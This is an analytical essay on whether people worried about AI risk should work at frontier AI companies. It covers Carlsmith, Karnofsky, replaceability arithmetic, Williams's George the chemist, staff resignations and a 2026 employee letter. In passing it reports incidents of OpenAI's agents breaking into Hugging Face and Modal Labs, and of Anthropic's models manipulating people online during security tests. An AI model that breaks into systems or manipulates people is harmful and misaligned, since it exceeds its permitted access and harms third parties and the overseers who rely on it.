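Carlsmith's beliefs are consistent with joining Anthropic. He condemns what the world as a whole is doing, but he was deciding only where one person should work while it continues. An engineer who thinks a dam should never have been built can still take a job strengthening it, though she would have more reason to hesitate if the owners raised the water level each time she did. Carlsmith's choice is open to the same doubt, because safety work may make a company more willing to build the next model.

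His fourth belief gives a lot of weight to what other developers will do. He noted that people can misuse this reasoning, for instance by saying that others will build AI anyway when they really just want to be part of the action. He also considered the argument that Anthropic should stop because it should act as it would want every developer to act. He answered that some competitors say they will continue whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's example would not persuade them to stop.

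In his later essay on restraint, Carlsmith made the point more exact with an example in which two countries can each rush to build superintelligence or go slowly. The risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the other country is rushing, getting there first lowers the risk by 10 points, but if it is going slowly, rushing raises the risk by 40 points. Each country therefore has reason to do whatever it expects the other to do, much like the two founders in the earlier example. However, a competitor who thinks the danger is imaginary will rush in any case.

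The only justification Carlsmith accepts for building superintelligence depends on how many such competitors there are. He thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wished he were more confident that it would do so then. He did not say what conditions would call for dropping out, although readers asked.

### Karnofsky on who would slow down

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and once ran Open Philanthropy, had joined Anthropic earlier in 2025 to advise on preparing for the risks of advanced AI. He defended the decision that July in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He began by admitting that he was not neutral, because he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He argued that the marriage also meant he gave up less than most people would by joining a company, since much of a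 nonprofit's value comes from its independence and nobody would regard him as independent wherever he worked. He did not think that everyone who cares about AI safety should follow him.

In the company's favor, he also cited two things a competitive frontier developer can do besides encourage a race to the top. It can make safety measures so cheap that rivals have little reason to refuse them. His example was a filter that makes it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help, which took effort to get working and more effort to make affordable. It can also report publicly how its models behave in testing and in use, which is valuable even if no rival copies anything.

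Karnofsky was most emphatic about the race itself, arguing that too many AI developers either do not believe in the risk or are willing to accept it. If Anthropic withdrew, he thought, they would be pleased to have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. Many people think it is wrong to work at a frontier company because they assume that every developer would like to slow down and keeps going only because the others do. Karnofsky agreed that racing would be unethical in that situation, as littering is, but did not think it described AI well. He expected only a slight slowdown even if everyone who shared his fears left the industry. He would welcome the slowdown in itself, but thought losing those people would make things worse overall.

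Karnofsky granted that the same withdrawal ten years earlier would have slowed AI more, though he doubted that anyone would have used the time well. He also said he would have "egg on my face" if it turned out that the leading figures all secretly wanted to slow down. More of the industry now seems open to a joint slowdown than he thought. Altman and Brockman have proposed shared limits on superintelligence, and akrolsmir's list of people who signed the July 2026 letter includes the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. But signing a letter is easy, and none of these people are among Karnofsky's examples of those unlikely to want a slowdown: Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and developers in China.

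Karnofsky was asked when he personally would stop if he ran a frontier AI company. He said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, but that no particular level of capability would decide it. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause would achieve, since it might lead to serious regulation or might only make rivals laugh. 80,000 Hours, which published the interview, discloses that he co-founded its largest funder.

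### Replaceability

Somebody else would probably take the job if you declined it, and that person will do something else if you accept, so a full comparison has to count what they would do in either case.

Suppose you would do 10 units of good in the job and your replacement would do 8. Outside the company, you would do 5 and your replacement would do 3.

| | You join | You decline |
|---|---|---|
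| Your work | 10 | 5 |
| Your replacement's work | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 13 | 13 |

You are better than your replacement at the job, and you do twice as much good inside the company as outside it, yet joining gains nothing. What counts is whether your advantage over the replacement is larger inside the company than outside:

gain from joining = (you inside − replacement inside) − (you outside − replacement outside).

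Here both differences are 2. Joining becomes worthwhile only when one of the figures changes.

For a safety role, the first figure to examine is your own value in the job. If you suit it so well that you would do 13 units of good instead of 10, joining gains 3. Carlsmith made this kind of claim when he said he was especially well placed to work on the constitution. His value outside, which he declined to discuss, matters just as much. If his independent writing were worth 9 units instead of 5, taking the job at the original 10 would leave the world 4 units worse off.

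The example also assumes that the company will find a replacement. If the post has an even chance of staying empty, declining is worth 13 half the time and 8 the other half, or 10.5 on average, so joining gains 2.5. 80,000 Hours reports that safety roles can be very hard to fill because they demand skill, a thorough understanding of the risks and sometimes many years of experience. The objection that someone else would fill the post is therefore weaker for a rare specialist than for one of many similar applicants.

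For a capability role, your impact inside the company may be negative. Suppose you would do 10 units of harm by speeding up dangerous AI, and a slightly weaker engineer would do 8. Joining gives −10 + 3 = −7 and declining gives 5 − 8 = −3, so joining is 4 units worse. The skill that made you valuable in the safety role makes you more harmful in this one. If nobody else would have filled the job, joining is 15 units worse.

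Some engineers reply that they are more careful than whoever would replace them. If this reduces your harm to 6, joining gives −6 + 3 = −3, the same as declining, because the 2 units of harm you prevent inside only offset the 2 extra units of good you would have done outside. Joining is better only if the careful engineer is much less harmful than the replacement, or could do little good elsewhere. Someone who thinks the company lowers the total risk would put positive figures in these rows, and could defend an ordinary engineering job much as Carlsmith defends his.

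### George the chemist

The calculation treats harm you do the same as harm you fail to prevent. The philosopher Bernard Williams attacked that assumption in 1973, in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart.

Williams imagined George, who has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health and small children, and cannot find work. His wife has to support the family, which strains everyone. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The colleague says the research will go on regardless, and if George declines, the job will go to an unscrupulous man who is likely to pursue the research with more zeal. George's wife sees nothing especially wrong with the work.

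A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, will conclude that George should accept, because his family gains and the weapons advance more slowly. Williams thought George would be right to refuse, but he was more concerned with how easily the utilitarian reaches the answer. He used "integrity" to mean the connection between a person's actions and the commitments they have built their life around, rather than honesty. If George has to drop his deepest commitment whenever someone else's plans change which act produces the most welfare, his actions no longer come from his own convictions. Williams thought that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, and that utilitarianism can't explain this responsibility.

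A consequentialist can reply that other people's lives are at stake too. If the keener chemist perfects a weapon that George would have delayed, its victims could fairly object that George put his own commitments ahead of their lives. A consequentialist can also accept much of what Williams wanted, because there may be fewer weapons if scientists reliably refuse such jobs, even if one refusal changes nothing. George should then follow the policy that would do the most good if people like him adopted it. The victims' complaint seems strong to me when the number of lives at stake is large and fairly certain, but George's colleague was only guessing at how zealous the other chemist would be.

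Carlsmith's choice is easier than George's in one respect, because a safety researcher does good by being good at the job, while George does good only by being worse at his than the other man would be. Carlsmith's work on Claude's constitution also carries out his commitment to making AI safe. George's position is much closer to that of an engineer who builds more capable models so that someone less careful won't.

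Williams's question still applies to Carlsmith, since he is helping an organisation that he thinks might destroy humanity. In a note, Carlsmith wrote that working for a harmful institution might be morally impermissible even if it has good consequences. He had a fairly strong intuition that for some people he knew, such work was both good and right, but he did not try to settle the matter in detail.

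### Career advice for and against

80,000 Hours sums up its recommendation as "it's complicated". It favours roles in alignment research, governance, information security and the design of policies for releasing models safely. It advises against most other roles, including sales, marketing, fundraising and building larger models, unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leaders. Someone in communications, for example, helps with whatever the company is doing.

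The 80,000 Hours guide also has advice for people who have received an offer. It says companies have sometimes encouraged applicants for risk-reducing roles to try out for different ones, so people need to notice if their work drifts. It also advises them to keep friends and savings that don't depend on the company, and to be ready to quit. 80,000 Hours last revised the guide substantially in August 2024, and its comparison of companies is out of date. A newer 80,000 Hours page, *What should you do next?*, tells frontier employees that they have rare influence that "may disappear soon". Two of its three examples are people who left OpenAI and did influential work elsewhere. These examples support taking such a job for the experience more than staying in it.

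Joe Rogero tells software engineers never to take jobs at frontier AI companies, and Yoshua Bengio has since urged safety-minded staff to leave them. Rogero's June 2025 essay is the strongest case against joining because it addresses safety roles directly. It proposes judging labs by whether they would notice that they were failing. He argues that companies use alignment research to make better products, and that safety work gives them an excuse to keep scaling. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model how to behave. Researchers developed it partly for safety, and it made chatbots marketable.

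He also doubts the other benefits of working inside a frontier company. A new recruit who hopes to raise the alarm will probably see less than the senior staff who already plan to raise it, and can do so only once. Anyone good enough for such a company to hire could do good research elsewhere. He is unconvinced by the argument that an insider can be better than the alternative, because he would not want humanity's future to depend on his not being too good at his job. He thinks people who make that argument give up on government too early, and he encourages engineers to go into policy and technical governance.

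One reply is that outside research has little effect unless someone inside a company understands and uses it. Rogero answers that if outsiders produced a reliable method, the companies' ordinary engineers could apply it. Another reply is that small improvements are worth a great deal. Suppose that the companies have a 20% chance of solving alignment, and that independent researchers, given enough time, have a separate 80% chance. A recruit who raises the companies' chance by 0.01 percentage points raises the chance that somebody succeeds by only 0.002 points, because the improvement matters only in the 20% of cases where the independent researchers fail. If the recruit also speeds up AI enough to reduce the independent researchers' chance by 0.0025 points, that cancels the gain.

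With the two chances reversed, the same recruit could lower the independent researchers' chance by up to 0.04 points before doing overall harm. Much of the disagreement between Rogero and people who take these jobs is therefore about where a solution is likely to come from. Rogero expects the companies to fail, so he sees little to gain by joining them. Carlsmith is nearly as pessimistic about their current plans, but he thinks the best remaining hope is to use AI systems to do alignment research, and the most capable of those systems are inside the companies.

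## Employees who joined for the mission and then resigned

Joe Carlsmith arranged his finances so that he could afford to leave Anthropic if he changed his mind. Several people who joined OpenAI or Anthropic for much the same reasons have since changed their minds. They still think the stakes are enormous, but each came to doubt one of the later premises after working there.

### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

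Jan Leike joined OpenAI in 2021 because he thought it was the best place in the world to study alignment. In mid-2023 he and Ilya Sutskever began jointly leading a new "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than they are. OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power. According to Tech Brew's summary of an investigation by *The New Yorker*, the team received about 1% or 2%, on the oldest hardware.

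Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time before reaching what he called a "breaking point" (Fortune, 2025). Sutskever left the same month, and OpenAI disbanded their team. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks. He had stopped believing the fourth premise about OpenAI but evidently still believed it about Anthropic.

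Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, had hoped that OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it got closer to human-level AI, but he lost confidence that it would and left in April 2024. At the time, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition after a public outcry, and he kept his shares. His refusal is still strong evidence of sincerity, because he expected to lose them when he refused. He went on to found the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for. In August 2024 he estimated that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

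### Jacob Coxon and the race

Jacob Coxon, whose September 2026 resignation Goertzel described, had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He worked first at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic, which he considered more cautious, according to AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). He left the industry after four months there.

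In the seven posts announcing his resignation, Coxon explained why people who fear AI keep building it, and gave different reasons for OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, he wrote, understand the stakes but believe that no one else will act responsibly, so they must get there first despite the risk. If he is right, many of OpenAI's staff have not fully taken in the first premise, while Anthropic's staff hold the second and fourth so firmly that they treat the danger as a reason to hurry.

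Coxon mainly disputed the second premise. He asked researchers whether they should just keep working because "it's happening anyway", or use the moment to call for different conditions. He thought that incidents such as the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had made it easier for American companies to agree on pacing, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. He wrote that anyone who meant to rush through alignment research should first have "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available", which puts the burden of proof on the builder. In his 2015 email, Altman assumed that nobody could stop AI. Coxon wants people who rely on that claim to have looked hard for a way to make it false.

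Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". So when he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, he was condemning the race and predicting where it would lead, not reporting misconduct. Four months is a short time to judge a company, but few people have trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic and can compare them. He said that Anthropic sometimes seemed to suffer from "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people there justify pushing ahead.

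Someone who comes to think that building more capable models is harmful has a clear reason to stop, but losing one pretraining researcher barely slows a company that can hire another. Coxon's posts probably had more effect than his absence. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views within five days. Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and Yoshua Bengio later drew on Coxon's words when he urged others to leave. In this case, leaving may have made more difference than joining did, but others who plan to resign can't count on such an audience.

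### Joe Benton, David Robinson and the limits of working inside

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about ten days before Coxon resigned. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes safety researchers who want to do right by the world and feel trapped. If they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, but if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. They face the choice that Bernard Williams gave George the chemist, except that they already have the job.

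Benton looked for a third course and decided to join the outside evaluator METR, for reasons that bear on the fifth premise. He believes that people can build the technical means to hold AI progress to roughly today's pace. The obstacles are a lack of political will and the risk that companies that restrain themselves together will break antitrust law. He doubts that political will can develop while the public cannot see what the companies are doing. A company could lose control of its systems, or enter a period of extremely rapid self-improvement, without anyone outside knowing. If so, a safety researcher may do more good by making companies easier to inspect than by working for one of them. Anthropic deserves some credit for this option, since METR's work is more useful when companies let its evaluators in.

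Benton, who worked on safety at Anthropic, also casts doubt on one piece of evidence for the fourth premise. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's models manipulated people on the internet during security tests, which was bad but less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. Benton thinks the difference was "partly a matter of luck", though an admirer of Anthropic could take it as a sign of greater care. Benton also thinks competition leads every frontier company to spend too little on safety.

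A few weeks later, David Robinson complained about how OpenAI works from day to day. He had worked there for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that the company's culture was broken and that the problem was deeper than any missing rule.

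OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson, who thinks the company has thrived on this method but that it "guarantees periodic failures" whose scale grows with the systems' capabilities. Trial and error is a good way to learn only while the errors are small enough to recover from. If each failure does three times as much damage as the one before, the fifth does 81 times as much as the first, even if the company has learned something from each of the previous four.

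Robinson urges AI companies to adopt safeguards like those of nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. In the same week, OpenAI shelved a model that had failed the company's safety tests, which a company that cared only about the next launch would not have done. Robinson could answer that finding the fault after the model is finished is still trial and error.

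Leike responded to a careless employer by joining a more careful one. Moving to another AI company would not solve Robinson's problem, because he thinks AI companies in general are not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He still accepts that how people build AI changes the outcome, but he thinks the people who know how to build dangerous things safely mostly work in other industries.

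### Shaya Zarkesh and motivated reasoning

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, where he first trained Claude to operate computers and later led a team that built internal research tools. He joined because he believed the world would be better off if the people developing very capable AI understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. He left around the end of August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better. He then spent three months talking with hundreds of people, including employees of rival companies, before publishing an open letter to his former colleagues.

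*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes Anthropic as a company that attracts altruistic people and Amodei as driven by immense care for the world. Zarkesh accuses no one of bad faith, but he thinks the trouble starts with these good intentions. If a company is more likely than its rivals to do good, then keeping it ahead is also a way of doing good. A precaution that might make the company lose its lead no longer looks like a sacrifice of profit for safety, because losing the lead seems dangerous too. It disturbed Zarkesh that Anthropic needed such a strong case before it would make a decision that risked falling behind.

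He sees the result in how the company's strategy changed. At first Anthropic was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Then it planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He also counts the dropped promise to pause among the safety policies that gave way to competition.

This reasoning depends on other companies being less trustworthy. Zarkesh writes that the more charitably Anthropic views them, "the harder it becomes to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds". Good news about a rival is therefore awkward for people at Anthropic, even though anyone who fears AI should welcome it. Believing that OpenAI is reckless also spares individuals who think of themselves as altruists from considering that their own work may be harmful, which they find extremely uncomfortable.

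Motivated reasoning of this kind doesn't require anyone to lie or ignore evidence. An Anthropic employee might ask what commercial advantage lies behind a safety measure when OpenAI announces it, but how much good it will do when Anthropic does. Both questions are sensible, and the bias comes from asking each about only one company. It is hard to notice when all one's colleagues are clever, kind and doing the same. Zarkesh says he did not appreciate the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left.

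Staff who are right about their own company's risk can still be wrong that its presence lowers the total risk, if they overestimate the risk from rivals. In the earlier example, the company's AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and the company has a 25% chance of building first. Assume also that its competition adds 2 percentage points to its rivals' risk. If the rivals' risk without the company would have been 20%, its presence lowers the total from 20% to 19%. If their risk would really have been 14%, its presence raises the total from 14% to 14.5%.

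Zarkesh praises Anthropic for the example it has set on safety and openness, the alignment research it has shared, its work with politicians on regulation and its efforts to make people aware of the risks. He describes its decisions to admit outside evaluators, delay a training run and move researchers to safety work as "meaningful unilateral sacrifices". He weighs this against the pressure it has put on OpenAI and Google and the help it has unintentionally given to China, where developers can use the outputs of Anthropic's models to train their own. He is most concerned that its distrust of its competitors and of China has made cooperation harder. He doesn't want the company to close, and thinks it could do extraordinary good from its present position if its people questioned some of the beliefs that got it there.

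### If the distrust is deserved

But if Anthropic's rivals really are less trustworthy, almost everything Zarkesh describes would look the same. Its employees would distrust those rivals, want to stay ahead of them, hesitate to give up ground for an agreement a rival might break, and be tempted to drop promises nobody else was keeping.

Probability theory gives a way to say how much the employees' distrust should count. An observation changes the odds that a claim is true according to the rule

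new odds = old odds × P(observation if the claim is true) / P(observation if it is false).

Suppose Anthropic's staff would distrust the company's rivals with probability 0.95 if the rivals deserved it, and with probability 0.85 if they did not, because of the pressures Zarkesh describes. The ratio is about 1.1, so an outsider who began at even odds that the rivals deserve distrust should move only to about 53% on learning that the staff distrust them. If Zarkesh is right about the pressures, an outsider therefore learns very little from what Anthropic's staff think of OpenAI. This is not evidence that the staff are wrong, but an outsider needs evidence from people with less need to believe that the rivals deserve distrust.

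Some of that evidence favours distrust. Leike, Kokotajlo and Robinson formed their opinions of OpenAI while working there, and the superalignment team's shortage of computing power doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique, calls Anthropic's plan deeply flawed but grants that the company's models are "obviously less prosaically misaligned than OpenAI's", meaning roughly that they misbehave less in ordinary use. That concession is more credible because it comes from a critic, who has little reason to flatter Anthropic.

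Other evidence suggests that the distrust has gone too far. Coxon had worked at OpenAI and thought poorly of it, yet he found Anthropic's fear of it excessive at times. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity figures, which companies normally guard closely, without any assurance that others would do the same. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch". He acknowledges that OpenAI may prefer a pacing rule based on perplexity because it would suffer less than its rivals under one, so someone at Anthropic could reasonably be suspicious.

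A company's response to proposals for verification is a better test of its motives than its feelings about its rivals. People with good reasons to distrust their rivals should want an agreement with strict checks, because these reduce the need for trust, while people who need the distrust to justify their own work will tend to find fault with the checks too. Amodei supports outside testing, embedded evaluators and government power to block dangerous models, which looks more like well-founded distrust. Zarkesh replies that there will be reasonable objections to almost any way of pacing AI, and that Anthropic may find it hard to separate them from its competitive interests. A single objection wouldn't be evidence of this, but a series of objections that all protected Anthropic's lead would support his view.

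The same suspicion can apply to Zarkesh. Someone who has given up a good job has a reason to conclude that leaving was right, and after hundreds of conversations with people outside Anthropic, he may have absorbed their biases in place of his former colleagues'. But unlike most people at Anthropic, he has had the chance to compare the two groups.

### The people who stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he put the chance of this within the next decade above 10% (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

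Hubinger's figure is less unusual than his job. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. The survey did not limit the risk to ten years, as Hubinger did, so he is more worried than its typical respondent. Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, vouches for his sincerity and points out that he was working on these problems long before there was money in language models.

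The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport was more shocked by such replies than by Coxon's resignation. The title of his piece, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, conveys his objection. To someone outside the industry, a person who admits to such a risk and returns to work the next day can seem to be making a threat.

Hubinger did not explain in that post why he stays, but his other statements suggest a reason. He described the risk from current models as low. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), posted under his username in November 2025, he wrote that most current language models were "pretty well aligned" and that he worried about later ones. If that is right, alignment research still has time to help, and he leads a team that does it with access to some of the most capable models. He first wrote the essay for colleagues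 at Anthropic, so he was not hiding his doubts from them.

Samuel Marks, another researcher who stayed, wrote in a personal capacity that developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible companies. He said the plan, so far as there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment to align their successors better than people can align today's systems. He added that many staff "desperately want to slow down", which was the purpose of the employee letter he signed in July. He works at Anthropic because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely. Like Carlsmith, Marks relies on the fifth premise and doesn't need to defend the company.

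The people who left and the people who stayed therefore agree about most of the facts. Hubinger's estimate doesn't determine what they should do, because higher stakes make harmful work worse and useful work better. The right choice depends on the work each person does. Coxon trained more capable models, and Zarkesh's tools helped others do many kinds of research, while Hubinger and Marks study how to make models safe, so all four could have made the right choice. Benton is the hardest to fit into this pattern because he gave up a safety job. He and Hubinger disagree about whether someone with their skills can do more good inside a company or by inspecting it from outside.

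### Who leaves, who stays and who speaks

Public resignations are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. Suppose a company has 100 safety staff, 40 of whom think it does more harm than good. Half of those 40 leave, along with 6 of the other 60. Without anyone changing their mind, 77% of the 26 who left think the company is harmful, compared with 27% of the 74 who remain. If only the disillusioned explain themselves in public, the public will hear from nobody who left for an ordinary reason. A reporter who interviews only the remaining staff will underestimate how many of the original 100 thought the company was harmful.

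If as many people left as Kokotajlo estimated, their departures may have changed the balance of opinion among OpenAI's safety staff in 2024. Zarkesh says that few people leave Anthropic, so departures should distort opinion less there, but hiring also skews opinion if a company recruits people who already accept its argument.

Fear can also keep people quiet. In early October 2026 OpenAI parted with three safety researchers, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist until July, replied that the kind of information mattered a great deal, 爱范儿 reported. The accusation may have been fair, but colleagues who didn't know the details had a new reason to be careful about what they said.

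Timing affects which resignations people hear about. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril", and about a million people saw his post in two days. Leike's post had reached 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes Coxon's far larger audience partly to public anger about data centres, which had grown sharply since Sharma's warning. He also cites the theory of "availability cascades", in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the number of views isn't evidence of whether a warning is correct.

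The most useful parts of this testimony are statements one would not expect from someone in the speaker's position. Coxon condemned Anthropic but said he had not seen it compromise safety. Zarkesh doubted that the company made the world better but praised its recent sacrifices. Hubinger, who kept his job, admitted that his employer had no plan for superintelligence.

Money also influences the decision to resign. Some readers of Robinson's essay wanted anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to be required to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. They suspected that people discover principled objections once they are rich. Coxon doesn't fit that suspicion well, because he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he kept shares in OpenAI. The readers still have a point, since an employee with millions in the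 bank can more easily afford to resign and speak out than one still waiting for their first shares. Disclosure from employees who stay and defend their company would be at least as informative, because they usually have more to lose if its share price falls.

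## The July 2026 employee letter and what staff achieved from inside

Most employees who share Jacob Coxon's fears have kept their jobs, and some defend staying by saying that employees can steer a company from inside. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of competing developers signed a joint letter about the pace of AI development. Over the next nine weeks several company leaders called for slowing down, OpenAI cancelled the launch of a new model, and six companies signed a safety accord at the White House. If the signatories caused these changes, the fifth premise is stronger, because a person could do good at a frontier developer by adding to the pressure from staff. But attacks by runaway AI agents, public alarm and the threat of regulation were also pushing the companies toward the same steps.

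Two earlier protests are easier to judge, because in both of them staff made a demand of their own employer.

### Project Maven and the return of Sam Altman

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, a programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Staff learned of it in early 2018, and several thousand signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that the company should not be in the business of war. About a dozen resigned. In June Google told employees that it would not renew the contract, and less than a week later Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Staff pressure is the obvious explanation, because no law or accident prevented a renewal and leaked emails suggested that Google's managers had hoped for much more such work.

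The protest changed what Google did, but other contractors carried on the work and the Pentagon still got the system. Google also dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. A year later, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The letter soon had nearly a thousand signatures. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* noted that the signatories' employers were reportedly negotiating at the same time to accept the arrangement Anthropic had turned down.

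The other protest took place at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission, not to its investors. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft had offered them jobs. The signatories complained that the board had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". By 22 November Altman was back, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

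If OpenAI's collapse would have made a good outcome for humanity more likely, the directors were right that the mission allowed it. They may still have been wrong about Altman, and they explained themselves so badly that staff had little reason to trust them. Staff also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion and the sale might well have fallen through without Altman. Whatever their reasons, staff overruled the directors, whose job included stopping the company if necessary. Someone who joins a developer to restrain it will have colleagues who can use the same power to keep it going.

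### What the July letter asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder. The signatories wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outpace anyone's ability to control them, and that society might need "the option to buy time". They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

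On the first day 1,134 people signed the letter, 267 of them anonymously, by akrolsmir's count. They included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 by early August. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. By that estimate, about 96% of the staff at the three companies did not sign, but many of the best-known people did, including Amodei, several of his co-founders and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen. Musk's xAI was the only large developer Mowshowitz found conspicuously missing.

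The signatories turned to the government because they thought no company could realistically slow down alone. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who said the companies wanted a neutral authority to verify any slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. Geoff Penington, who signed at OpenAI, also mentioned the antitrust problems of slowing down together. In effect, the signatories accepted the second premise, that somebody will build the technology anyway, as true for now, and asked the government for the means to change that.

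The letter was also easy for employers to accept because it addressed the government, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within a day. Their leaders had already asked for something similar. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 5 June that Anthropic wanted a way for developers to verify that rivals around the world had slowed or stopped. The following week, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. The letter is therefore poor evidence that staff can influence their employers. One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on managers, as in 2023, and doubted that this one would persuade a government so reluctant to hand decisions to international bodies.

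The letter may still have changed what the companies expected of each other. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. In the earlier example of two founders who would both rather hold back, each builds because they expect the other to. That expectation should weaken when a rival's senior researchers publicly ask for the means to slow down, though the letter gave little reassurance about xAI or developers in China.

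People with very different views could sign the same text. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, complained that the wording understated the danger and wanted it to mention an option to stop before automated research ran out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred that wording, but expected that many people would not sign a letter containing the word "stop". The number of signatures therefore measures support for preparing, and is a poor guide to how many people wanted to slow down immediately.

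### Whether staff caused the slowdown calls of September

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Musk responded that "Dario is right" and that Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was considering slowing down. Staff may have affected the timing, since Coxon had resigned only days earlier and several of his former colleagues had publicly agreed with him. But staff pressure probably doesn't explain Musk's support, because he had said since 2023 that he would slow AI down if he could, and his company was the one missing from the July list.

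Altman had a more obvious reason, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Modal Labs in July. He called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development while society adapted.

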